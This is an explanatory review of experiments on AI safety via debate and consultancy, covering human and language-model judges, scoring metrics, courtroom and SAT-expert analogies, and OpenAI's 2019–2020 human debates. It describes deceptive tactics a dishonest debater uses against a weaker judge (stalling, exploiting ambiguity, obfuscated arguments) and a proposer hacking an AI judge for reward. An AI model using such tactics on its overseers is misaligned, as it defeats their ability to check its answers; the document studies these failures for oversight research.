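# Experiments on Debate and Consultancy with Human and Language Model Judges

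## What the experiments test and how they are scored

AI safety via debate is a proposed way of training and supervising AI systems. Two systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge who is less knowledgeable or less capable than they are decides which wins. Researchers have since tested the idea with people and language models. They usually compare it with consultancy, in which a single advisor argues for one answer, which may be wrong.

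The proposal addresses the problem of how to reward correct answers when people cannot check them. Developers commonly train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training makes the highly rated kind more likely. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that if the raters cannot tell true answers from false ones, this training produces models that merely sound truthful. Having another model do the rating (reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF) doesn't remove the problem, because that model also makes systematic errors, which the model in training can learn to exploit. Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight.

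*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) is based on the idea that a person who cannot check an answer may still recognise a flaw in it once someone points it out. The claimed flaw may not be real, so someone must be able to rebut the criticism too, and so on. In the proposed game, two agents each answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a human judge then picks a winner. One agent's gain is the other's loss, and both train by playing against copies of themselves. The debates are not needed after training, because their purpose is to produce a model that gives good answers in its opening move.

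Their example is a question about where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge sees only the line of argument that two well-informed opponents thought decisive, not every consideration for and against each place.

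Debate depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "in the debate game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They support it with an analogy from complexity theory. A judge that is a fast algorithm able to check a single answer can solve problems in the class NP by asking one agent for checkable answers. By judging a debate between perfect players, it can solve problems in PSPACE, which computer scientists believe is a much larger class. But the theorem assumes perfect play and a judge that correctly applies a fixed rule to the finished debate. Human judges may miss a sound rebuttal or fall for a slick one, so different judges can reach different verdicts on the same lie and reply. Irving and colleagues therefore treat whether the claim holds in any particular setting as an empirical question. Their only experiment, on images, used a machine as the judge.

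*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) gives some reason not to take the claim for granted. It reports experiments in which people talked with a language model that argued for one side. Among people with little confidence in their first answer, the model was as persuasive when it argued for a falsehood as when it argued for the truth. It was less persuasive with falsehoods only when the person was already confident of the truth. No opponent argued against the model in those conversations. The debate experiments are meant to measure whether adding an opponent restores the truth's advantage.

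### One question under each protocol

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) includes a debate about a science-fiction story that the judge has not read. The question is who Teena is and what she does in the first two chapters. In both answers, she is Eddie's friend and neighbour and goes on a hike with him. In answer A, which is correct, they look for uranium, find no radioactivity and eat lunch. In answer B, he spends the hike teaching her about isotopes.

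An unaided judge sees only the question and the two answers and has to pick one. The wording gives little indication of which is correct, so the judge should score near 50% over many questions. This baseline also serves as a check on the materials, because a high score would suggest that the judge already knew the story or could tell from the answers themselves which was correct.

Now suppose the judge has a consultant whom the experimenter has told to defend B. The consultant can quote a passage in which Eddie explains how scientists make ordinary elements radioactive in an atomic pile. The passage is genuine, so the software that checks quotations against the story marks it as verified. The judge can ask where in the story it occurs but may not think to, and the consultant has an incentive to answer vaguely.

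In the debate, the debater for B used this passage. The debater for A replied that Eddie gives the explanation at dinner, well after the hike, and quoted Teena's mother asking him what a radioisotope is. This left the judge with a narrow point to decide and evidence about it. Khan and colleagues note that a lone consultant could easily have found convincing quotes for either answer.

Finally, a judge with full access reads the whole story and answers directly, which gives a rough ceiling on accuracy. This ceiling is below 100% because some questions are ambiguous or faulty. Michael and colleagues asked their debaters afterwards how correct the official answers were, and used the replies to estimate the best achievable accuracy at about 92.5%.

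Experimenters try to keep the amount of text equal, because otherwise two speakers could give the judge more information than one speaker could. Khan and colleagues ran three rounds and capped every transcript at 900 words, with 150 words per argument for each debater and 300 for a consultant. The protocols also differ in who chooses the answers. In assigned consultancy, the experimenter makes the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time, while in open consultancy the consultant chooses which answer to defend. Some newer studies replace the two matched debaters with a proposer, which writes its own solution, and a critic, which assesses or attacks it.

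### Two ways of making the judge weaker

No superhuman AI is available for testing, so experimenters have to create the disadvantage a judge would have relative to one. They have done so either by hiding information from the judge or by choosing a less skilled judge.

Most of the hidden-information studies use QuALITY, a set of 6,737 multiple-choice questions about long English texts. Pang, Parrish and colleagues introduced it in *QuALITY* (2021) as a reading test for machines. The texts average about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the question writers had to read each text in full first. To find out which questions needed careful reading, the researchers gave five people 40 seconds to skim or search the text, then 5 seconds to choose among four options. A question counts as hard if most of these five got it wrong, while a majority of readers with no time limit agreed on an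 answer and found the question unambiguous. About half the set, 3,360 questions, meets this definition. On a sample of these, the majority vote of new readers with no time limit was right 89.1% of the time.

The debate studies usually use hard questions about science-fiction stories and pair the correct answer with the wrong answer that earlier readers found most tempting. Because the stories are invented, general knowledge is almost no help in choosing between the two. In Michael and colleagues' experiments, judges began 91% of debates with a confidence between 45% and 55%. It is less certain that a language model judge starts without relevant knowledge, because the stories are in the public domain and may have been in its training data.

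Debates about a hidden story also need some evidence that a debater cannot forge, and the verified quotes provide it. Irving and colleagues had already observed that it's useless to debate how a coin landed if nobody ever shows the coin. Khan and colleagues concede that without the quotes, the debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story and the judge could not find out.

A weakness of this design is that debate might raise accuracy just by getting the right paragraph in front of a judge who lacks the facts. We would then learn little about whether debate helps a judge who has all the facts but can't follow the reasoning. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, therefore added tasks in mathematics, logic and science where judge and debaters see the same material and differ only in ability. They ran one set of very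 difficult science questions both ways, once with an explanatory article that only the debaters could read and once with no article.

A capability gap is harder to control than a hidden text. If the judge can solve most of the problems alone, debate has little room to help, and if the judge is too weak, it may not follow the arguments. The size of the gap also varies widely among pairs that count as a strong debater with a weak judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports how often each model solved the tasks alone. On a set of visual logic puzzles, the debater, Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved 62.5% and its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5%. On programming problems, the debater in one pair solved 73.7% and the judge solved 65.2%.

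### A different thing with the same name

Many papers on "multi-agent debate" don't test this hypothesis. They study a method in which several copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers, revise their own, and often vote at the end. The aim is a better answer from the group, with no weaker judge to convince and no incentive to mislead. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, tested the method on seven benchmarks and found that majority voting alone accounts for most of its gains. In their mathematical model, discussion by itself leaves the expected share of correct answers unchanged. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) likewise reports only a slight average advantage over voting. These results are disappointing for group discussion among models, but they don't bear on whether an argument between opponents helps an outside judge.

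### The measures

Accuracy is the share of questions on which the judge picks the correct answer. For assigned consultancy the experimenter averages over the two possible assignments:

accuracy = ½ × (accuracy when the consultant defends the right answer + accuracy when the consultant defends the wrong one)

A judge who believes every consultant thus scores exactly 50%.

Calibration concerns whether a judge's confidence deserves belief. Someone who is 80% sure on a hundred questions should be right on about eighty. The expected calibration error sorts the verdicts into bands of confidence, commonly ten percentage points wide, and takes the average mismatch:

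ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |share correct in band b − average confidence in band b|

Here n_b is the number of verdicts in the band and N the total. The Brier score, another common measure, is the average of (p − y)², where p is the probability the judge gave to an answer and y is 1 if that answer was correct and 0 if it wasn't. Lower is better for both. Michael and colleagues also gave judges a reason to report calibrated probabilities by scoring them with log₂(p) − 0.05t, where p is the final probability on the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge asked for another round. A judge who stops at once and says 50% gets −1. After two extra rounds, 90% on the right answer gets about −0.25 and 90% on the wrong answer about −3.4.

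When a judge accepts or rejects a single proposed solution, accuracy can mislead, because right and wrong solutions need not be equally common. Count the four outcomes: true positives (TP) are correct solutions that the judge accepts, false negatives (FN) correct ones that it rejects, false positives (FP) wrong ones that it accepts, and true negatives (TN) wrong ones that it rejects. Then

F1 for correct solutions = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

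F1 for wrong solutions = 2TN / (2TN + FP + FN)

macro-F1 = the average of the two

Elasky and colleagues chose macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for correct and wrong solutions, because consultancy tends to make judges agree with the proposer and accuracy would reward that. For example, if a proposer is right 60.8% of the time, a judge who accepts every solution has an accuracy of 60.8%, which looks like modest skill. The judge's F1 is 0.756 (1.216 / 1.608) for correct solutions but zero for wrong ones, since it never catches any, so its macro-F1 is 0.378.

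Macro-F1 has its own bias, though. On the same solutions, a judge who tossed a coin would score about 0.49, well above a judge who accepted everything, although neither would have evaluated the solutions. A protocol that only made the judge's verdicts more evenly divided would therefore appear to improve them.

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is less open to this:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

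The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) runs from −1 to 1, and a judge who tosses a coin gets 0 on average. If a judge accepts everything, the formula gives zero divided by zero, which statisticians by convention also count as 0. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, use the MCC to detect judge hacking, in which a model wins reward through the judge's errors instead of by being right. In an invented example, 60 of 100 solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 54 of those and 12 of the 40 wrong ones, for an MCC of 0.62. Later in training, the proposer is no better at the task but has learnt to make wrong solutions look good. The judge still accepts 54 correct solutions but now also accepts 34 wrong ones, so the share of solutions that earn reward rises from 66% to 88% while the MCC falls to 0.08.

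The same study also reports the share of the performance gap recovered. This measures the trained model's own answers, where the earlier measures concern the judge's verdicts:

share recovered = (result with debate − result without) / (ceiling − result without)

The model reached 72.63% accuracy when trained against the judge alone and 74.74% when trained with a critic as well. Training on the answer key, which serves as the ceiling, gave 77.30%. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap, but the gain was small, at 2.11 of 4.67 points.

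### Three yardsticks that can disagree

The most direct test of debate is whether the judge does better after a debate than alone. Comparing debate with consultancy is a narrower test, which measures what an opponent adds when the judge already has an advisor. The two tests can give different results. In the 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues, debate beat assigned consultancy on every task, but it had little or no advantage over a judge working alone when no information was hidden from the judge. The researchers think consultancy was probably a weak baseline because the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time.

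The remaining yardstick is a trend. Training would reward debaters for winning, so it matters what happens to judge accuracy as they get better at it. Researchers measure persuasiveness by win rate, the share of debates in which the judge sides with a given debater, averaged over both assignments of the answers. From many such pairings they can compute Elo ratings, as in chess:

chance that debater 1 beats debater 2 = 1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

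A rating lead of 200 points means winning about 76% of the time. Win rates and ratings can be calculated without knowing the correct answers, so developers could train on them where no answer key exists. The hope is that judges' accuracy rises with the ratings, which happens if training helps the honest side more than the dishonest one. When Khan and colleagues made their models more persuasive, judges became more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancies. High accuracy with today's debaters doesn't guarantee that accuracy will rise as debaters improve, and even if it does rise, judges could still do worse than they would alone.

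## Evidence from courts and competitive debate

Courts in the United States and other common-law countries use a procedure much like the one Irving and colleagues proposed for AI. Each side presents its own evidence and attacks the other's, and a judge or jury decides. In an inquisitorial procedure, the court directs the investigation. Lawyers have long argued over which procedure is better at finding the truth, and economists and psychologists have studied the question with mathematical models and laboratory experiments.

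### Why opposed interests can bring out the facts

In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) examine the common belief that competition between interested parties brings out all relevant information. They assume that the information is verifiable, so a party can withhold evidence but cannot forge it.

A shrewd decision maker may not need competition. If a seller can prove what condition a car is in, the seller of a perfect car will do so. A buyer who gets no proof can then infer that the car has some fault, which gives the seller of a slightly worse car a reason to prove its condition too, and so on down to the worst car. But the buyer has to know what the seller could have shown and what the seller wants. A naive buyer, who judges only by the evidence the seller presents, will overpay.

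Competition can protect a naive decision maker if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. In a hypothetical case, a court awards whatever loss is supported by the documents it has seen, and the complete file supports $60,000. If the documents seen so far support only $40,000, the claimant gains by producing the missing receipts. If they support $80,000, the defendant gains by producing a refund slip that the claimant left out. At any figure other than $60,000, one of the parties gains by producing more documents.

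This works only if, for every wrong decision, somebody wants to correct it and has the evidence to do so. It fails if both parties prefer to hide a fact, or if only one party has the fact and benefits from hiding it. Milgrom and Roberts therefore find that competition is not generally enough for an unsophisticated or poorly informed decision maker. The court in the example must also understand each document once it sees it. Debates over a hidden story with verified quotes come fairly close to meeting these conditions, unlike debates in which the judge can see everything but struggles with the reasoning.

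Other models directly compare the adversarial procedure with the inquisitorial one, in which the arbitrator investigates alone. Shin, in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, finds the adversarial procedure strictly superior even when the arbitrator is, on average, as well informed as the two parties. An arbitrator who hears from interested parties can learn from a party's silence, because a party with evidence that helped its case would normally have produced it.

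Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, get a less favourable result. They treat each procedure as a way of estimating an unknown quantity. The adversarial court works from the difference between the most favourable pieces of evidence that each party produces, while the inquisitorial court takes the average of a neutral sample. Neither procedure is always more accurate, and elementary statistics gives some idea why. If the evidence is spread evenly between fixed limits on either side of the truth, the midpoint between the two most extreme pieces tends to be a better estimate than the average. If most of the evidence lies close to the truth and a few pieces lie far off, the average is better, because the extremes are mostly flukes.

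Emons and Fluet's *Accuracy versus Falsification Costs* drops the assumption that nobody can falsify evidence and lets each party misrepresent it in its own favour, at a cost. Each party distorts the evidence less when both testify than when it testifies alone. This is an argument for hearing both sides even when some lying is possible, though some distortion may remain.

### Paid experts and mathematics problems

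*Nothing But the Truth* (Boudreau and McCubbins, 2008) studied competing experts in an experiment with 324 students. The students answered two-option problems from the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college admission test. They had 60 seconds for each problem. They won 50 cents for a correct answer, lost 50 cents for a wrong one, and lost nothing for a blank. A control group worked alone. In the other groups, the experimenters picked two students before each problem, showed them the correct answer, and had them recommend "a" or "b" to the rest.

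One of these experts gained 50 cents for every student who answered correctly and lost 50 cents for every one who answered wrongly. The other expert's payments were reversed. Everyone knew the two had opposite interests, but the students did not know which expert gained from correct answers.

In the basic version the experts could give only a letter, which proves nothing, so Milgrom and Roberts's condition of verifiable evidence did not hold. The experimenters then added one of three things:

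- a fine for lying, of $1, $5 or $15
- a 50% or 100% chance that they would check both statements and replace any false one with the truth, in some versions with a fine for a lie they caught
- an exchange of reasons, in which each expert had up to three turns to support an answer and reply to the other, and the students read the transcript

Boudreau and McCubbins (2009), in *Competition in the Courtroom*, later broke the results down by the students' SAT mathematics scores and by problem difficulty, counting a problem as hard if fewer than half of the control group got it right. These are their estimates of average earnings per problem, in cents. One estimate slightly exceeds the possible maximum of 50 because they come from a regression.

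| Condition | Lower-scoring students | Higher-scoring students | Easy problems | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No experts | 9 | 16 | 29 | 2 |
| Experts give a letter only | 7 | 19 | 25 | 13 |
| Experts exchange reasons at no cost | 27 | 34 | 45 | 12 |
| $1 fine for lying | 28 | 32 | 44 | 36 |
| $15 fine for lying | 35 | 36 | 53 | 40 |
| 50% chance of checking, no fine | 32 | 29 | 50 | −9 |
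| 100% chance of checking, no fine | 26 | 32 | 45 | 38 |

Bare recommendations tended not to help overall, but they did help when both experts told the truth, because students reasonably took agreement as a sign that the answer was right. In their 2008 summary, Boudreau and McCubbins say that competition by itself improves decisions, which is a stronger claim than their comparison with the control group supports.

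The exchange of reasons is the version most like an AI debate. The expert on the students' side always told the truth and the other always lied, so the students had a contradiction to resolve. They earned far more than students who worked alone, but the improvement over recommendations without reasons came from the easy problems. On hard problems they earned 12 cents, compared with 13 when the experts gave only a letter. Boudreau and McCubbins suggest that the reasons were too difficult for most students to follow, or that the experts ended up accusing each other of lying. This is discouraging for debate, which is meant for hard questions, although 60 seconds is a short time to weigh an argument about a hard question.

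Exchanging reasons helped weaker and stronger students about equally, although Boudreau and McCubbins also conclude that it closed the gap between them. Both groups gained about 18 cents when experts could exchange reasons freely, and the gap was 7 cents, the same as with no experts. The gap lost statistical significance because the second estimate was much less precise, with a 95% interval from −6 to 22 cents.

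Fines helped more on the hard problems. A $15 fine made lying unprofitable whatever the students did. A $1 fine should have been too small to deter lying, since an expert could earn $5.50 by misleading 11 students. Yet it worked almost as well, and the experts were not significantly less truthful than under the $15 fine. A 50% chance of checking, with no fine, left students worse off on hard problems than if they had worked alone, perhaps because they trusted statements that nobody had checked. But the results for partial checking are erratic. Adding a $1 fine for lies that were caught raised earnings on hard problems to 43 cents, while a $2 fine raised them only to 14 cents.

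Research with mock jurors casts doubt on two protections against bad science that the US Supreme Court named in its Daubert decision, cross-examination and opposing evidence. According to the review *Expert Evidence*, Kovera, McAuliff and Hebert found that cross-examination did not seem to make jurors more sensitive to flaws in a study's method. Levett and Kovera found that an opposing expert made jurors more sceptical of expert evidence without making them better at telling good research from bad. A judge in an AI debate who reacted in this way would discount both debaters and guess.

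### Championship debaters against language models

Competitive debating provides much evidence about who is persuasive but almost none about who is right. Organisers assign the sides, so debaters must often defend positions they reject, and the judges score how well each side argued. Champions have learnt to win from either side, which is a useful skill for experiments. Michael and colleagues at New York University used trained student debaters for their study.

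*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared competitive debaters with language models. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policy positions they expected to argue best, did about eight hours of paid research each, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Members of the public rated their agreement with one of these positions from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either a debater or an AI system, and then rated their agreement again. The models included Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

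The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points relative to a control group that chatted with a model about something non-political. The AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters (95% interval 3.1 to 6.1). Forty-three debaters then returned for eight hours of practice with a tool that let them argue against the AI, see how far each of their own conversations had shifted opinion, and read what the AI would have written in their place. They improved by about one point, which could have been due to chance, and still trailed the AI by 4.1 points.

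The gap between the AI and the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points (−1.7 to 1.6) when the experimenters held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed. The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. Under these limits, the number of checkable factual claims the AI made per conversation dropped from about 37 to about 12.

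Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how far opinion moved, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Thirteen averages aren't enough to establish the cause. The constraint also changed length and speed together, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. Still, the AI's advantage seems to have come from delivering more information faster, whether or not it was true. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether people felt that their partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05).

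Tom Stafford, a psychologist quoted in Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* (2026), is more hopeful. He argues that if facts are what persuade people, then people can be persuaded only of what one can reasonably claim about reality. This is reassuring only if listeners can recognise false claims, but Hackenburg and colleagues found that false claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones.

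When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

Only one side spoke in all of these conversations, so the study is better evidence about consultancy than about debate. An opponent might have exposed the false claims, or might have added 37 more for the listener to sort through. The result does support the word limits in debate experiments, since a speaker can win through volume alone. It also suggests that a consultant without a word limit would be much more dangerous than one with a limit.

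### Where the comparison with courts breaks down

Witnesses in court can face prosecution for perjury, and the experiments with fines suggest that even a small penalty can have a large effect. But to impose a penalty, someone has to establish that a statement was false. Boudreau and McCubbins could fine every lie because they knew the correct answers. Developers want to use debate on questions whose answers they do not know, so they could penalise only the parts of an argument that they can check, such as a misquotation.

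Penalties also do little against people who have convinced themselves of something false. *The Adversarial Bias* (2025), a review of research on legal procedure, argues that playing an adversarial role distorts how people in the legal system interpret the evidence in their own case. The experts in the SAT experiments knew which answer was correct, but an expert witness who has spent months on one side of a lawsuit may sincerely believe a wrong answer.

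Rules of evidence allow a trial judge to exclude unreliable material before the jury hears it. In most AI debates, the only comparable rules are word limits and checks on quotations.

In other respects courts are the harder setting, because one party may have a much better lawyer or far more money for investigation. Demougin and Deffains (2008), in *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting*, analyse a model in which the adversarial procedure always achieves a given level of justice at lower social cost. The inquisitorial procedure may still be better overall in this model, because private wealth limits what each side can spend on its case and the state can control spending when it investigates. Two copies of the same language model start with equal skill and resources, although the facts may still favour one of them. Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973), in *Discovery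 and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, considered an uneven distribution of favourable facts so common in legal disputes that they made it a variable in their experiment.

Real trials also provide no dependable standard of truth against which to compare a jury's verdict, a point Boudreau and McCubbins quote from the jury researcher Shari Seidman Diamond. Court records therefore can't show how often the adversarial procedure reached the right result, no matter how many cases they cover. Boudreau and McCubbins chose mathematics problems because these have known answers, accepting that an SAT question is very unlike a trial.

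## OpenAI's exploratory debates between people, 2019–2020

When Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018, language models could not yet argue about a difficult question in ordinary prose. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, argued that researchers did not have to wait for better models. They wanted to learn how well people judge arguments, and they could study this right away by having human debaters stand in for the models. Interface designers use a similar method in "Wizard of Oz" studies, where a person secretly plays the part of a program, but in the debates the judges would know that the debaters were human.

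Irving and Askell wanted to test whether the winning strategy for a given task and judge is honest. Honest debaters might beat untrained opponents only because most people lie badly, whereas a trained AI system might lie easily. They worried most about this kind of error, in which an experiment makes a method that doesn't work look successful. They also suspected, though they called this only an intuition, that good judges would improve with the debaters' help, while skilled debaters would learn to exploit a poor judge's biases.

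Irving and Askell both worked at OpenAI, where staff had already tried a few debates about theoretical computer science before lay judges. In one, the judge sided with the liar after misunderstanding the question. The honest debater couldn't tell what the judge was thinking, so never corrected the mistake. In the next, the judge could ask questions throughout. One debater falsely claimed that quantum computers can quickly solve a logic problem known to be hard. The other pressed for an exact description of one step, then quoted a sentence from Wikipedia to show that the step broke a basic rule of quantum mechanics. The judge and several people who read only the transcript all identified the liar. Irving and Askell offered this debate as an illustration and warned against treating it as data.

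### Giving up the statistics

In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI began looking for rules that would let a person get correct answers from experts in a subject the person doesn't understand. According to *Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020), the team first planned a conventional experiment, with free-text statements of up to 350 characters and a large number of judges from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The experiment would have compared the judges' accuracy after a debate with their accuracy unaided and after reading a single explanation of either answer, much as in assigned consultancy.

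The workers rushed, so the team switched to better judges who could question the debaters. The debates still didn't work reliably, even when very able and motivated judges spent about an hour on them. The researchers saw no sign of the systematic advantage that the honest side should have in theory. They stopped comparing judges with baselines and instead aimed for judges to pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading.

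Most questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short problems that need little mathematics but mislead most people. In one, an ice cube with a large air bubble floats in water, and the question is whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when the ice melts. It stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water and melts into that same weight of water. Everyone saw the same question, so the judge's disadvantage was a capability gap. The team had also tried hiding a text from the judge, but preferred physics because it made judges deal with unfamiliar concepts. The team dropped a question about Slinky springs because videos showed the answer but nobody could find a convincing explanation.

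Team members and paid contractors played the debaters. One defended the correct answer honestly, while the other defended a worse answer and could mislead. The researchers told the judge that exactly one debater was trying to be truthful, so the judge could look for evidence of a lie instead of weighing two whole cases. When the honest side lost, the researchers tried to identify the trick that had beaten it and wrote a rule to block it. If a set of rules worked, they planned to test it with harder questions and more determined liars.

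### The liar's tactics and the rules against them

The earliest problem was evasion, which also appears in transcripts from later studies. In one debate about melting ice, the honest debater had just won agreement on a simple case and asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice varied in density. The dishonest debater asked what "the density varying" meant, suggested one possible reading, and then asked the honest debater to explain an earlier answer. According to Barnes and colleagues, the dishonest debater was pretending not to understand to stall and take over the discussion, though a judge could easily take this for a fair request for clarification. Debates like this kept returning to the same points, and judges lost track of which objections had been answered.

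The team therefore replaced free text with rounds that narrow the dispute. Each debater supports a position with two to four short claims and then objects to the other's claims. The opponent may concede an objection or challenge it, and one challenged objection becomes the only subject of the next round. The winner of the last round wins the debate. In the team's illustration, one debater says there are nine prime numbers up to 20 and the other says eight. They narrow this to whether there are five or four primes up to 10, and then to whether there are two or one between 5 and 10, a range small enough for the judge to count the primes.

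Dishonest debaters also won by controlling how the judge thought about the problem. They broke it down in a misleading way, then made claims that were each true but led to the wrong answer. Honest debaters who only attacked this breakdown did worse than those who presented a rival account. Under the new rules, both debaters therefore wrote at the same time, and each had to make a positive case as well as attack the other's. A later rule let the honest debater challenge the overall implication of an argument when no single claim in it was false.

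These tighter rounds made ambiguity a bigger problem, because 250 characters leave little room to define a term. One dishonest debater argued that when air escapes from an iceberg, "the iceberg" sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, it does displace more water, but some of that water replaces what the air bubble used to displace, so the tub need not overflow. If it means the ice and the air together, the amount of water displaced doesn't change. Neither meaning supports the whole argument, but the debater could use the first when the opponent questioned the displacement and the second when the opponent questioned the overflow.

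Barnes first thought of making debaters write down in advance every claim they might need, but there were far too many. She told Filan (2021) in an interview that the solution, cross-examination, came from Chelsea Voss, who had worked on a similar device in complexity theory. The system saves a copy of a debater when the debater writes a sentence, and the opponent can later ask that copy what the sentence meant. The copy has no information about which part of the argument has since come under attack, so it cannot choose the convenient meaning. If it answers that "the iceberg" means only the ice, the honest debater attacks the step from displacement to overflow. If it answers that the air is included, the honest debater attacks the claim about displacement. If its answers differ when it is asked several times, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction.

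In theory, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a class believed to be larger, in which even the proof of an answer may be exponentially long. But it requires questioning an earlier copy of a debater, and the experimenters could not copy a person. They proposed that if an answer surprised the questioner, both debaters should return to the round where the disputed term first appeared, fix its meaning and replay the debate from there. This depends on good faith, since a losing debater could keep sending the debate back. They also proposed having the question answered by a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate. Barnes and colleagues say that cross-examination seemed to help in practice, but any trial with people tested a substitute for it. They also suspected that cross-examining actual copies might make training unstable, because a dishonest debater would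 have to be unpredictable to its opponent, a copy of itself, while staying consistent with its own earlier copies.

Barnes and Christiano (2020) list further fixes in *Debate update*. One addressed debates that depended on probabilities. If a claim has a 98% chance of being true and the dishonest debater says 99.99%, a judge who rewards whoever came closer to the outcome will prefer the exaggeration 98 times in 100. They therefore had the debaters maximise a score that heavily penalises misplaced confidence. With natural logarithms, for example, the exaggerator gains about 0.02 points over the honest debater each time the claim is true and loses about 5.3 each time it is false, so honesty scores higher on average.

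Another rule change addressed stalling. When the debater who chose the next topic was picked at random, a dishonest debater could keep returning to the same question and prevent the debate from ending. The new rule deducted a small part of a debater's score for each choice. An honest debater can accept a few deductions, expose the error and make up the lost points by winning, while a dishonest debater facing a sound argument loses points without finding an error. The rule works only if the honest debater knows where the error is.

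### Errors that neither debater can find

Barnes found a case where this failed while playing both sides of a debate about which of two pipes would squirt water farther. She believed that, without friction, both must squirt equally far, since otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. But Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, seemed to show that one pipe had higher pressure and would squirt farther. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure this argument was wrong but couldn't say where it went wrong.

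Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem and show how a dishonest debater could produce such arguments deliberately. To defend a false statement, F, the debater picks another statement, A, that is as likely to be true as false and that neither side can settle, then claims that A is true and that A implies F. Exactly one of these claims is false, the first if A is false and the second if A is true. The honest debater knows this but doesn't know which one to attack. The dishonest debater can defend each claim by splitting it in the same way, using a new unsettled statement, which gives four claims of which exactly one is false. After ten rounds of splitting there are 1,024 claims, and still only one is false. The debate follows a single path down to one claim, so an honest debater who has to guess at every split will end at a true claim 1,023 times out of 1,024, and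 the judge will rightly find nothing wrong with it.

The judge can't distrust an argument just because it is long, since a correct answer may need a long argument too. Barnes and Christiano wrote out less than half of an honest argument for a physics question, and it already had about 30 steps. A dishonest debater can claim that such an argument must contain a mistake somewhere, and an honest debater would say the same about an obfuscated argument. An expert may sense the difference from experience, as when someone who has solved many mechanics problems notices an oddly roundabout method. But the expert would then have to justify that sense to a judge who lacks the experience.

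This greatly limits what debate can guarantee. The PSPACE result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, who can always find the false step. Barnes and Christiano argue that if computing power is limited, we can trust only conclusions that the debaters could verify with the power they have. In that case, the debaters might as well write out the whole argument and let an automated checker read all of it.

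The logical construction is sound, but the evidence that debaters can use it on real questions is weaker. Barnes and Christiano believed they could construct such arguments for every physics question they had studied. When a reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, Barnes replied, "Not systematically." She told Filan in the interview that the team had not established the problem firmly enough that others should necessarily believe it, though she was pessimistic about it.

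*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explains why natural ways of breaking a problem into simpler ones run into the same difficulty. Theorists have since proposed protocols to avoid it. At least one of these requires that small errors in the probabilities of the sub-claims do not change the conclusion. Some plans for showing that an AI system is safe already assume that such a protocol will work.

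### No accuracy rate and no control group

The OpenAI team could learn a lot from a few debates, because one clear transcript is enough to show that a set of rules can fail. Showing that a new rule works is harder. In its two reports, the team did not state how many debates took place, how often the honest side won, or whether judges ever reached the 90% target. It also did not report testing the old and new rules on the same questions with comparable judges. Because it did not report how judges did alone or with a single advisor, readers can't tell whether debate helped the judges.

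It can reasonably be argued that the statistics should wait. Comparing debate with a baseline needs many verdicts, which pushes experimenters towards cheap, shallow debates, and a slight average improvement would do little to reassure anyone relying on debate to train a very capable system. But the researchers could have counted verdicts and compared the result with their own 90% target without a control group.

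The team also changed how it chose judges. When it later recruited them through Positly, another online service, it accepted only people who answered all five questions on a critical-reasoning test correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong. It wanted careful readers who knew little physics. Any improvement after that could have come from the judges as easily as from the rules.

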